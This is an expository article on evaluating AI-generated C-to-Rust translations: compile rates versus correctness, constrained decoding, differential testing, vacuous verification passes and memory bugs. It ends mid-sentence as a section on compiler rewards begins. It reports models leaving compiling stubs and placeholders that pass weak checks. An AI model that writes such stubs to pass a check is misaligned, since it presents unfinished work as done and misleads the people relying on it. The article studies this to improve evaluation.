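*Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI models' translations of 300 C programs into Rust. Each C program served as the specification for its translation. Differential testing compared the outputs of the two programs on the same inputs, which came from a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates unusual inputs. A translation was a full success only if it compiled and matched the C program on every input.

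The main model was Qwen3-4B, which is small by current standards, with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The study compared two ways of using the compiler with it. In the ordinary method, the model writes a whole translation, the compiler checks it, and if there are errors, the model sees the error messages and tries again.

The new method, decoding time verification, checks the program while the model is writing it. After each statement, block or function, the software closes off the unfinished program so that the compiler can process it. If the check fails, the software deletes the latest statement, and the model rewrites it using the error message. If the same error keeps coming back, the software deletes the surrounding block or function instead, because the cause may be earlier in the code. Both methods limited the model to writing 16 times as much text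 as the C program contained.

| Qwen3-4B, 300 tasks | Errors reported after each attempt | Errors reported during writing |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 217 | 246 |
| Matched the C program on every test | 28 | 25 |
| Full successes among compiling translations | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| Average share of tests passed (0 if it didn't compile) | 23.9% | 22.4% |

The new method produced 29 more translations that compiled than the ordinary method did, but three fewer that were correct. The difference of three could easily be due to chance, since eleven tasks succeeded only under the ordinary method and eight only under the new one.

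Most of the wrong translations failed more than a few tests. With the ordinary method, translations that compiled passed about a third of their tests on average. Fuzzers tend to produce strange inputs that the C program was never meant to handle, which may explain some of the failures but probably not so low a pass rate.

The compiler was the only check while the model wrote code, so nothing steered it towards the right output. Zhou and colleagues ran the differential tests partly to make sure that the model wasn't reaching its higher compile rate by writing stubs. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the average test score runs from a fall of 5.2 percentage points to a rise of 2.3, so the results don't rule out a hidden loss of correctness, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that they do.

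The results are also consistent with a modest gain in full successes. If the 29 additional translations had been right as often as the others, there would have been about four more full successes, too few to distinguish from chance in 300 tasks. On 100 of the tasks, switching off parts of the new method lowered the number that compiled from 85 to between 70 and 79, and full successes from 10 to between 5 and 8. The drops in full successes were also too small to be significant, but they suggest a benefit.

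The additional translations were probably less reliable than the rest. About 50 tasks had a translation that compiled only under the new method, and the published percentages imply that four of those translations fully succeeded. These tasks were presumably harder, since the ordinary method's translations of them didn't compile.

The pattern was different with Gemma-4-E4B, a Google model. When it translated 200 programs, 185 of the translations compiled under the ordinary method and 170 under the new one, but each method produced 30 full successes. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters, the number that compiled rose from 92 to 97 out of 100.

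### What a compile pass tells an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator knows how often a model's programs are correct on some kind of task, and then learns that a particular program compiles. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{compiles}) = \frac{P(\text{correct and compiles})}{P(\text{compiles})}.$$

A program that doesn't compile can't run, so every correct program compiles. "Correct and compiles" therefore means the same as "correct", which gives

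$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{compiles}) = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{compiles})}.$$

When a program compiles, the probability that it is correct rises by a factor of $1/P(\text{compiles})$. For Qwen3-4B with the ordinary method, this factor is 1.38, which raises the probability from 9.3% to about 13% ($0.093/0.723 \approx 0.13$). For the best Qwen3-30B-A3B result, with a compile rate of 97%, the factor is only 1.03, so an initial estimate of 50% would rise to 51.5%.

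A failed compile is much more informative, because it lowers the probability to zero.

How much a successful compile raises the probability that a program is correct depends heavily on how the model produced the program. On its first attempt, without compiler feedback, Qwen3-4B produced a translation that compiled for 49 of the 300 tasks (16.3%). Compiling at that stage multiplies the probability of correctness by about 6. The factor falls to 1.38 after repeated attempts with error messages, and to 1.22 when the code is checked as the model writes it. The compiler is equally strict in all three cases, but with its feedback the model produces more wrong programs that compile. Someone who receives only the finished code can't tell how many attempts it took.

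The same calculation in terms of odds shows the role of false acceptances:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{compiles})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{compiles})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{1}{P(\text{compiles} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last probability is the share of wrong programs that the compiler accepts. With the ordinary method, Qwen3-4B did not fully succeed on 272 tasks, and its translation compiled on 189 of them, or 69%. With checks during writing, its translation compiled on 221 of 275 such tasks, or 80%. As a side effect, the new method increased the rate of false acceptance.

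These calculations treat a program as correct if it passes the available tests, so the true probability of correctness may be lower, both before and after the program is known to compile. The rates also come from one model and one kind of task.

The formula gives an upper limit if a check rejects some correct programs, as can happen in TypeScript, where a program with type errors can still run. Zhou and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B add types to 150 JavaScript programs. When the code was checked as the model wrote it, 46.0% of the results passed the TypeScript compiler and a linter, and 26.7% also passed under the compiler's strict settings. Some of the programs that failed the strict check may still have worked correctly.

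### Whole projects

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used larger programs, 100 C projects from GitHub averaging 958 lines. For each project, the researchers wrote the function signatures in safe Rust and adapted the existing tests. They put `unimplemented!()`, a stub much like `todo!()`, in every function body so that the compiler could check the signatures before the models wrote the bodies.

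Each model saw the tests as well as the C code, so passing them is weaker evidence of correctness than passing held-out tests, which the model never sees. In a sample of 25 projects, the C tests ran only 67% of the code on average.

In the first setting, the models made a single attempt. In the second, they had three rounds of repair using compiler errors, and in the third, they had three rounds using both compiler errors and test failures. For each setting, the table gives the number of projects that built and the number that passed their tests.

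| Model | Built, single attempt | Built, repair with compiler errors | Built, repair with test failures too | Passed, single attempt | Passed, repair with compiler errors | Passed, repair with test failures too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 | 68 | 63 | 19 | 31 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 | 78 | 65 | 22 | 29 | 40 |
| OpenAI o1 | 32 | 69 | 54 | 15 | 28 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 52 | 42 | 7 | 18 | 22 |
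| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 35 | 30 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Virtuoso | 2 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably solve more of the tasks, but the relation between compile rates and test pass rates is still informative.

Here, compiler feedback clearly produced more correct programs. With o3, 33 more projects built and 12 more passed their tests. But the additional builds were less reliable. For o3, 54% of the projects that built in a single attempt passed, compared with 36% of the additional ones, assuming that the repair rounds didn't change projects that already built. For Claude Opus 4, the corresponding shares were 51% and 20%. The false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 54% for o3 and from 27% to 69% for Claude Opus 4.

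Adding test failures to the compiler errors given to the models reduced the number of projects that built but increased the number that passed their tests. For o3, builds fell from 68 to 63 while passes rose from 31 to 48. Khatry and colleagues attribute the lost builds to bolder changes in what the code does, which can introduce new type and borrowing errors. The method with the higher compile rate had fewer passes for every model in the table except Virtuoso, where the two methods tied. SWE-agent, which lets a model edit files and run builds by itself, also produced fewer builds but more passes. When it repaired Claude 3.7's first attempts, 41 projects built and 32 passed, compared with 54 and 23 after ordinary repair with compiler errors.

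The errors that remained after repair help explain the gap between compile rates and test pass rates. With repair, the share of o3's translated projects with borrowing errors fell from 21% to 2%, but the share with unimplemented functions fell only from 34% to 27%. For Claude 3.5, borrowing errors fell from 27% to 6%, while unimplemented functions rose from 37% to 55%. Models often reached their output limit or left a placeholder with a comment that the function would be similar to another one. A file cut off halfway usually fails to compile, but a stub usually compiles, so compiler messages don't flag it for repair.

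The two C-to-Rust studies also show what kinds of errors the compiler catches in AI-written code. In the short programs that Zhou and colleagues used, the most common error in failed first attempts was calling a method the type doesn't have, which affected 79 translations. Mismatched types affected 66, missing traits 61, and names the compiler couldn't find 49. Such mistakes rarely appear in the studies of public bugs.

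Errors about moving and borrowing weren't among the six most common. This may partly be because the compiler doesn't borrow-check a function that has already failed type checking, so a type error can hide a borrowing error. In the larger projects of *CRUST-Bench*, borrowing errors were common, and 42% of o1's first attempts had at least one.

### Misleading counts of test failures

A program that doesn't build is never tested, so a weak model can have few test failures because few of its programs build. In a single attempt, only two of Virtuoso's projects built, and both passed their tests. Claude Opus 4 had 21 test failures but solved 22 tasks.

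The pass rate among builds has the same flaw, since it is 100% for Virtuoso and only 51% for Claude Opus 4. Dividing passes by the number of tasks gives a fair comparison, 2% against 22%. Similarly, the fall from 13.0% to 10.2% among Qwen3-4B's compiling translations doesn't by itself show that the new method made the code worse, because the second group included harder tasks. On the 195 tasks where both methods produced a compiling translation, the rates were closer, at 12.3% and 10.8%.

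This selection effect can also distort comparisons between programming languages. Suppose a model attempts the same 100 tasks in Python and in Rust and solves 60 in each. All 100 Python programs run, and 40 fail their tests. The compiler rejects 30 of the 40 wrong Rust programs, so only 10 fail their tests. Counting only test failures makes the model seem four times as reliable in Rust, although it solved the same number of tasks in both languages.

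Rust still has an advantage in this example. A user who runs no tests ends up with 40 wrong programs in Python and 10 in Rust, and the share of accepted programs that are correct is 60% in Python and 86% in Rust. This advantage shrinks if the model revises the 30 rejected programs until they compile but some of them are still wrong.

### Ruling out type errors in advance

Constrained decoding can also prevent compile errors by restricting what a model may write. A language model writes a program in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding discards any token that would make it impossible to complete a valid program.

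Earlier systems mostly applied this method to syntax. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extended it to types for a substantial part of TypeScript. The paper found that 94% of the compile errors in the TypeScript code it studied were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

In one example, the code so far was `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. `parseInt` reads a whole number from text, so it must be given text. CodeLlama 34B, a model from Meta, continued with `, 10)`, which the type checker rejects. The constraint ruled this out but allowed `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. CodeLlama then wrote that and completed the program correctly.

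To decide which tokens to allow, the software searches for operations that lead from the current type to the required type. Here the current value is a number and the required type is a string, and calling `.toString()` converts the number to a string.

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with tests. When models wrote programs from descriptions or translated them from another language, compile errors fell by more than half, but the number of functionally correct programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5%. The increases are relative, so a success rate of 50% would rise to about 52% or 53%.

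A gain this small is to be expected if most programs compile anyway. In a later study of the same six models, between 91.8% and 98.3% of their unconstrained HumanEval programs compiled at the least random setting. At the lowest of these rates, halving the compile errors would raise the compile rate by 4.1 percentage points, from 91.8% to 95.9%. If the newly compiling programs were correct as often as those that already compiled, the number of correct programs would rise by 4.1/91.8, or about 4.5%.

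The gain was much larger for repairing code that didn't compile, where the constraint increased the number of correct repairs by 37% on average.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) found that constraining models with the method of Mündler and colleagues reduced correctness. The researchers generated about 57,000 programs for HumanEval and 47,000 for MBPP. Unconstrained models passed the tests more often in every comparison, and all but two of the differences were statistically significant.

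For CodeLlama at the least random setting, the constraint raised the compile rate on HumanEval from 92.6% to 94.9%, but the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 50.3% to 46.5%. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the constraint lowered the compile rate from 98.1% to 90.9% and the test pass rate from 82.3% to 72.3%.

The constraint can lower the compile rate because some runs reach a time or length limit and leave the program unfinished. For Qwen-2.5-32B, this happened in at most 3.5% of runs, so it can't explain the whole fall of ten percentage points. The share of programs that compiled but failed their tests also rose, from 15.8% to 18.6%.

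Biagiola and colleagues trace the problem to the constraint rejecting valid programs. The constraint doesn't support some ordinary TypeScript features, including calls to functions that come later in the file. Without the constraint, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The constraint would have blocked 982 of them, or 23%.

One task was to count the even and odd palindromic numbers up to a given limit. Without the constraint, the model called a helper function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. With the constraint, the model had already written `is` when the software blocked the rest of the name, so it wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for "not a number". It then wrote a helper function that it never called, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers.

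In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it reached the limit. It assigned especially low probabilities to programs that ended this way, but when both methods solved a task, it assigned their solutions about the same probability. This supports the explanation that the constraint does harm by pushing the model away from programs it would normally write.

To test a constraint without this defect, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a format that Cargo and other build tools use for settings files. TOML is simple enough for the constraint to allow every syntactically valid file. They measured how often a model's file was valid and how often it exactly matched the right answer.

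| Model | Valid files, unconstrained | Valid files, constrained | Exact matches, unconstrained | Exact matches, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.9% | 87.2% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 89.8% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 91.7% | 91.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The largest model gained nothing, and the smallest gained the most because it made the most errors that the constraint could prevent. TOML files describe data and contain no calculations, so preventing format errors should help more with them than with programs.

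The constraint also had to allow the model's usual formatting. When the researchers forbade the optional space before an equals sign, the largest model's exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. The stricter rule still allowed only syntactically valid files, and omitting the space doesn't change what data a file can contain.

### Compiler messages for unfinished Rust

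Constrained decoding rules out tokens without giving the model a reason, and it doesn't let the model go back and change an earlier line. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't offer for many of their best models. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by sending unfinished Rust code to the ordinary compiler.

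Suppose a model is writing this function and has just typed the final dot:

```rust
fn f(mut v: Vec<i32>) -> i32 {
    let first = &v[0];
    v.push(4);
    let n = first.
```

The function can no longer compile as it stands, because it uses `first` after the `push`. But the compiler can't report this yet, since the code isn't a complete program. The researchers' software, which they call a sealor, turns it into one:

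```rust
fn f(mut v: Vec<i32>) -> i32 {
    let first = &v[0];
    v.push(4);
    &first;
    hole()
}
```

The fourth line still uses `first`, and `hole()` stands for everything still missing. `hole` is defined as `fn hole<T>() -> T { panic!() }`, which is declared to return a value of whatever type the surrounding code needs and compiles for the same reason a stub does. The compiler now reports the borrowing error. The software changes the positions in the message so that they refer to the unfinished code, then passes the message to the model. The model can then go back to the second line and copy the number instead of borrowing it.

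Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove two properties of the method for a simplified version of Rust. The method never rejects an unfinished program that could still be completed into one that compiles, and at the end of a statement, it accepts only programs that could be completed this way. For Rust itself, they give informal arguments instead of a full proof.

Neither property concerns correctness. If a model starts writing `max` with `if a < b { a }`, which returns the smaller number, the check accepts the code because some completion of it compiles.

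The experiments covered seven models, including frontier models available only through an API. The tasks were translating C projects into Rust and writing code for libraries whose functions had recently changed. In most combinations of model and task, the new method led to fewer compile errors and greater functional correctness than reporting errors only after the model had finished.

*LLM-Based Rust Code Generation with On-the-Fly Compiler Feedback*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a very similar method, which also turns partial programs into complete ones for the compiler to check, but it puts more emphasis on speed. The paper reports that the method adds much less running time than compiling after generation, and that compile rates and functional correctness stayed the same or improved. It covers both frontier models and open-weight models, whose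 parameters are public.

These results are more favourable than those of Zhou and colleagues, who also checked unfinished Rust code but found no increase in correct translations. One plausible reason is the strength of the models. A borrowing error may be the only fault in a capable model's program, so that fixing it makes the program correct, while a small model's program is more likely to have other faults as well. This would fit the earlier figures, in which 36% of the additional projects that o3 got to build passed their tests, but only about 8% of the translations that compiled solely under Zhou and colleagues' method were full successes.

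The tasks may matter too. When a library has changed since a model's training, a compiler error can provide information that wasn't in the training data, such as that a function now takes a different argument. In a translation from C, the model already has the full source program. If it misinterprets what that program does, a compiler error is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

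## Re-tests of accepted translations from C to Rust

The original C program can reveal such a mistake, because running it shows what the translation should produce for almost any input, without anyone having to write a specification first. Most programming tasks come with only a description and perhaps a few examples, so translation has an unusually good test oracle.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester usually writes a harness, a small program that gives both versions the same inputs and collects the results. For a function, the result is the value it returns. For a whole program, it includes the printed text, any error messages and files, and the exit code, a number passed to the operating system when the program ends, with 0 normally meaning success.

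In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) define a correct translation in much the same way for TRACTOR, an American defence research programme on automatically translating C into Rust. They note that their definition relies on tests rather than a proof, so it covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise.

A difference between the two programs indicates a mistake only if the C program's behaviour on that input is defined. Suppose a C function returns `n + 1` and the harness calls it with the largest possible `int`. This overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the Rust version isn't wrong, whatever it does. Okhravi and colleagues are stricter in principle, and expect the translation to match any result the compiled C program reliably gives, even where the C standard would allow anything. But for now, their automatic scoring skips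 tests known to involve undefined behaviour.

The C program can also contain ordinary bugs. *Heimdall* (Dasu, 2026) reports nine bugs in the originals, found while translating 115 eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. A translation that fixes a bug no longer agrees with the original, so differential testing counts the repair as a mistake.

### 160 defects in eleven systems

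*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Each system's developers had reported a success rate based on their own automatic check. In 25 of the systems, the model revises its translation after test runs. Only six of these had results on inputs that played no part in the revisions. Only Heimdall's developers had tested their check by giving it translations they knew to be wrong.

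Hassnain re-tested the eleven systems that came with runnable copies of both the original C and the translated Rust. Almost all the inputs came from fixed scripts. For functions on whole numbers, the scripts tried the ends of the range and the numbers next to powers of two. For command-line programs, they tried options singly and in pairs.

A difference counted only if the C program showed no sign of undefined behaviour on that input. The program had to run without sanitizer errors under two compilers. It also had to give the same result at three optimisation levels and whether `char` was signed or unsigned. These comparisons can expose problems that sanitizers miss, such as reading uninitialised memory.

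Hassnain then grouped the differences by cause, so that a fault in the Rust code counted as one defect however many inputs exposed it. This gave 160 defects in 126 translations, with at least one in every system. Of these, 93 were outright errors (wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs), and another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 more, the Rust program followed a bug fix or a recorded answer instead of the C program, so whether those are mistakes depends on what the user wanted.

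The figures for the separate systems add up to about 980 tested translations, of which roughly 13% had a defect. This isn't an error rate for AI translation in general, because a "translation" here can be anything from a three-line function to a whole compression program, and some of the systems used models from 2024 or earlier.

Of the 126 defective translations, 86 had compiled and been accepted by the systems' own checks, including 56 with an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released version of the check never compared the C program with its Rust translation on an input that exposes the defect.

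### An assertion that no run reaches

More than half of these false acceptances, 48 of the 86, came from a system called VERT. One of its translations computes hexagonal numbers (1, 6, 15, 28 and so on). The C function is:

```c
int f_gold(int n) { return n * (2 * n - 1); }
```

The Rust translation, slightly tidied, is:

```rust
fn f_gold(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut result = 0;
    for i in 1..=n { result += i * 2 - 1; }
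    result
}
```

The loop in the Rust function adds up the first `n` odd numbers, which gives $n^2$. For `n = 3`, the C function returns 15 and the Rust function returns 9. The Rust function has no type errors or borrowing errors.

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) introduced a demanding check for such mistakes. It first compiles the original program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that many languages can target, and then turns the result into Rust by fixed rules. This copy is almost unreadable, but it should behave exactly like the original. A harness then calls the copy and the model's translation with the same input and asserts that the results are equal.

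VERT runs this harness both with random inputs from a tool called bolero and with Kani, a model checker for Rust that considers all possible input values at once. In the "bounded" mode, Kani follows each loop only up to a fixed number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting translations as having formal guarantees of correctness.

VERT's records list the hexagonal-number function as having passed both. But Hassnain found that the released Kani harness ran the translation on the fixed input 12 and gave the copy of the C program an unknown `n` that could only be 0 or 1, so no run could reach the assertion that compares the two programs. A working comparison limited to 0 and 1 would still have missed the defect, because $n^2$ and $n(2n-1)$ are equal at both values.

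Kani reports success when no possible run violates an assertion. If no run reaches the assertion, that is trivially true, and the pass is called vacuous. The easiest way to cause one is to assume something impossible:

```rust
let a: i32 = kani::any();
let b: i32 = kani::any();
kani::assume(a > b && b > a);    // never true
assert!(max(a, b) >= b);
```

Here `kani::any()` stands for every possible `i32`, and `kani::assume` discards the runs in which its condition is false. The condition is always false, so no runs remain and any body of `max` passes verification, even `todo!()`. A tester can detect the problem by replacing the assertion with `assert!(false)`. If verification still succeeds, no run reaches the assertion.

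VERT's records list 90 passes in Kani's bounded mode. According to Hassnain, none of these runs reached the assertion, and 21 were for defective translations.

The released command for random testing only repeats inputs saved from earlier runs, and just 2 of the 506 benchmark programs come with saved inputs. The records don't show whether the original passes came from this mode, so Yang and colleagues may have tested with more inputs than the released files contain. But nobody can confirm those passes by running the released command.

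### Missing inputs and partial comparisons

A different kind of false acceptance affected `tail`, a standard command that prints the end of a file. `tail -n 3` prints the last three lines and `tail -c 3` prints the last three bytes. *C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) translated `tail` in stages. A rule-based tool, C2Rust, first produced unsafe Rust that behaves like the C program. A language model then rewrote the program piece by piece, and C2SaferRust kept each rewrite only if the program still compiled and passed its tests.

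In the rewritten `tail`, the option `-c` has no effect. The C program records in a global variable, `count_lines`, whether to count lines or bytes. The rewritten code reads the option correctly but stores the answer in a new local variable with the same purpose. In simplified form:

```rust
static mut COUNT_LINES: bool = true;

fn parse_options() {
    let count_lines = false;     // should change COUNT_LINES
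}
```

The local variable disappears when the function ends, and the rest of the program still reads the global one, so `tail -c 3` prints three lines. The compiler accepts this, with at most a warning about an unused variable.

C2SaferRust's log shows that this rewrite passed. When Hassnain ran the same tests on the released program, two of the 27 failed, one because of this defect. Nitin and colleagues had reported that their finished programs passed every test, so the log and the released code don't match. The tests also ran only 76 of the 266 functions in `tail`, by Nitin and colleagues' count, so a rewrite of any other function passes as long as it compiles.

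Three of the accepted translations failed on an input that the check did run, but the check compared too little of the result to catch the failure. SACTOR (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis*) accepts a translated function if the original project's tests still pass when the C program calls the Rust version. In its translation of a poker-odds program, a stub returns `true` for every card. The project's test prints a failure message but exits with code 0, and SACTOR checks only the exit code, so it accepted the stub.

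C2SaferRust's version of `head`, which prints the start of a file, can lose the last part of its input. On the file used in its acceptance test, it loses 4,095 bytes. That test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a Linux device that behaves like a full disk, and checks only the error message and exit code. In the third case, the check ran the output of a translated compression program through a recovery tool, which repaired the damage before the comparison.

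Most of the other defects survived because no test used an input that exposed them. In a library translated by the system His2Trans, `buffer_append_n("hello", 1)` should append one letter but appends all five. The Rust function never uses its length argument, and the underscore in the argument's name, `_len`, suppresses the compiler's warning about this. None of the 14 tests that His2Trans ran on this library called the function. The original project had a test for it, which the translation fails.

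More test inputs don't help if they are all of the same kind. Syzygy reports that its translated compression program passed a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. The program gives the wrong result for an empty file, which is outside that range.

Held-out tests have the same limitation. The ACTOR system counts a translation as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. Hassnain found defects in 26 translations that ACTOR had accepted, and in 14 of them the only problem was in reading numbers. For example, C functions for reading an integer typically accept the leading space in `" 12"`, while Rust's usual function rejects it. These defects are less serious than a `tail` that ignores its options, but they could break a script that relies on the old behaviour.

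Checks generally caught a defect when they compared complete outputs on an input that exposed it. Hassnain found defects in six translations by FLOURINE, which compares C and Rust functions on automatically generated inputs. FLOURINE's check had rejected all six, but its developers still released them among the successes, along with 14 other files that the check had rejected.

### Planting bugs to measure a test

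Hassnain's harnesses could also miss defects. Mutation analysis plants known bugs in a program and counts how many the tests catch, which gives an estimate of how many defects the tests miss.

A correct body for `max` is `if a > b { a } else { b }`. Changing `>` to `<` makes it return the smaller number, and any test with two different numbers catches that. Changing `>` to `>=` has no effect on the result, because the operators differ only when `a` and `b` are equal, and then both branches return the same value. No test can catch this change, so it isn't really a bug. Such changes are hard to filter out automatically, and they make a test suite look weaker than it is.

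Hassnain started from translations that agreed with the C program and made one change at a time, such as replacing a comparison or adding 1 to a constant. Only changes that compiled counted, so the compiler had accepted every planted bug. The table shows the eight of the eleven systems with a catch rate. PtrTrans and AdaTrans are among the other three.

| System | Translations tested | Defective | Accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs caught in the re-test |
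|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | 78% (integers), 60% (arrays and floats) |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | 75% |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no record | 91% |

The count of 160 defects is therefore a lower bound, and probably a low one for C2SaferRust, where the harness missed four of every five planted bugs. About two thirds of the missed bugs that could have mattered were in code the harness never ran. Multiplying C2SaferRust's nine defects by five would not give a reliable estimate, though, because planted bugs are small random changes, and a model's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

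The same method would have exposed VERT's vacuous passes. If the developers had planted a bug in one translation and found that Kani still passed it, they would have known something was wrong with the harness.

In this study, an AI assistant did much of the work of grouping the differences into defects, classifying them and deciding which to exclude. To check its work, an author labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed about whether two of the 12 cases should count. One of these was a real defect that the assistant had excluded, and the final total includes it.

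The sample is small, so the total of 160 and the split into outright errors and edge cases are approximate. The underlying differences are more certain, because anyone can run both programs on the listed inputs and compare the results.

### Comparing formulas instead of outputs

However many inputs a harness tries, some remain untested. Symbolic execution runs a function on unknowns instead of specific numbers and produces a formula for the result. The formula for the correct `max` is `a` if `a > b` and `b` otherwise, while the formula for the body that always returns `a` is just `a`. Comparing the two formulas reveals the mistake without a test input.

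*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) used this method to compare 176 functions from five C projects with their Rust translations. Of GPT-4o's translations, 158 compiled, and 72% of the values they produced had matching formulas in both languages. Across four models, the method found 13 simple bugs and 12 distinct subtle bugs. The subtle bugs affected 20 translated functions.

One of the subtle bugs was in a library for reading CSV files, a plain-text format for tables. The C function sets the size by which a block of memory grows:

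```c
void csv_set_blk_size(struct csv_parser *p, size_t size) {
    if (p) p->blk_size = size;
}
```

GPT-4o translated it as:

```rust
fn csv_set_blk_size(p: &mut CsvParser, size: usize) {
    if p.blk_size != 0 { p.blk_size = size; }
}
```

The C version checks that the pointer `p` isn't null. A Rust reference can't be null, so a correct translation would leave the check out. GPT-4o's translation instead checks whether the old size is zero and does nothing if it is. A test that starts with any other size passes. Symbolic execution exposes the bug because the Rust formula has a condition on the old size that the C formula lacks.

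RustAssure counts the changes needed to turn one formula into the other rather than proving them equal, so it can report a difference between two formulas that always give the same number. In the two projects where Bai and Palit checked the results by hand, 86% and 88% of the reported differences were real mistakes. They found no mistakes that RustAssure had missed in those projects, but they could search only with existing tests, a fuzzer and their own reading of the code.

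RustAssure also examines each function separately and replaces any calls that function makes with unknown results, so it can miss mistakes in how functions work together. Hassnain found one in GPT-4o's translation of the same CSV library. With a certain option switched on, the C version distinguishes an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks, but the Rust version treats them the same. The library passes each field to a function that the user supplies, and RustAssure replaces that kind of call.

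### Memory errors that survive translation

People translate C into Rust mainly to get rid of memory errors. Hassnain's re-test can't show whether the translations achieve this, because it excludes every input on which the C program has undefined behaviour.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied those errors directly in *C-to-Rust Fallacy*. They took 116 C programs with known memory bugs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs written to contain particular flaws. The bugs included buffer overflows, uses after free and double frees. Four tools each translated all 116 programs, producing 464 Rust programs.

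At first, 342 of these failed to compile. The researchers let an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, try up to five times to repair each one, and 51 still failed. Of the 413 that compiled, 236 no longer had the original bug, but 177 still did. The tools had also introduced 77 new bugs.

| Tool | Failed to compile at first | Failed after repair | Original bug gone | Original bug kept | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
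| C2Rust-analyze | 98 | 29 | 39 | 48 | 52 |
| CROWN | 116 | 11 | 4 | 101 | 11 |
| C2SaferRust | 116 | 11 | 84 | 21 | 8 |
| FLOURINE | 12 | 0 | 109 | 7 | 6 |

Rust's guarantee depends on all the unsafe code in a program being correct, and much of this code was unsafe, so these figures do not show that the guarantee failed. The first three tools in the table start from the output of C2Rust, which turns C pointers into raw pointers, so the original bug compiles in Rust as it did in C.

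One of the new bugs shows the difference that raw pointers make. Some of the C programs reserve memory with `alloca`, which keeps it until the function returns. C2Rust replaced this with a vector declared in the same place. Simplified, the result was:

```rust
let mut data: *mut i32 = std::ptr::null_mut();
if condition {
    let mut fresh = vec![0; 10];
    data = fresh.as_mut_ptr();
}                                // fresh releases its memory here
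unsafe { *data = 1; }            // use after free
```

The borrow checker would reject this program if `data` were a reference. A later version of C2Rust fixed this particular mistake.

The tools then try to replace raw pointers with safe types, but each can leave some behind. CROWN keeps a raw pointer when its analysis can't determine what owns the memory, and the analysis stops early in complicated functions. After five failed attempts at a function, C2SaferRust restores the unsafe version, which brings the original bug back. FLOURINE prompts its model for safe Rust without raw pointers, but the model sometimes writes unsafe code anyway. In one example, the code manually freed memory inside an unsafe block, although Rust was going to free the same memory automatically.

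When the tools did switch to safe types, the results were much better. C2SaferRust and FLOURINE, both of which use language models, removed all 12 double frees in the collection, mostly by giving the memory a single owner. CROWN and C2Rust-analyze, which don't use language models, removed none.

Some fixes replace a memory error with a panic, so the program still fails. Chen and colleagues count 46 of the 77 new bugs as panics that could pass from a Rust function into the C code that called it, which they classify as undefined behaviour. Since version 1.81, released in 2024, Rust has stopped the whole program in this situation instead, so whether these 46 bugs occur depends on the compiler version. C2SaferRust, for example, uses a compiler from August 2022, before this change.

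The Juliet programs are short and artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to real projects. Chen and colleagues tried larger projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, but the tools couldn't process them. The researchers also didn't check whether the translations behaved like the originals, so a translation could remove the memory bug and still give wrong answers.

Developers of such tools often measure progress by how much unsafe code remains. Okhravi and colleagues count only operations that require unsafe code, since an unsafe block can also contain safe statements. Even this count can mislead. One team in the TRACTOR programme produced a safe version of a function, with an unsafe wrapper for C programs to call. The wrapper did all the work and never called the safe function.

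## Training experiments: the compiler as a reward

A misleading measure does more harm in training than in a progress report, because training changes the model to score better on it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A compile reward depends on whether the code compiles.

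### From verdict to reward

A compiler's verdict is only a yes or a no, which doesn't show how to change the billions of numbers inside a model. Reinforcement learning gets around this by comparing attempts. One common method, GRPO, which Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extend in *BoT-GRPO*, has the model write several programs for the same task and calculates an advantage for each:

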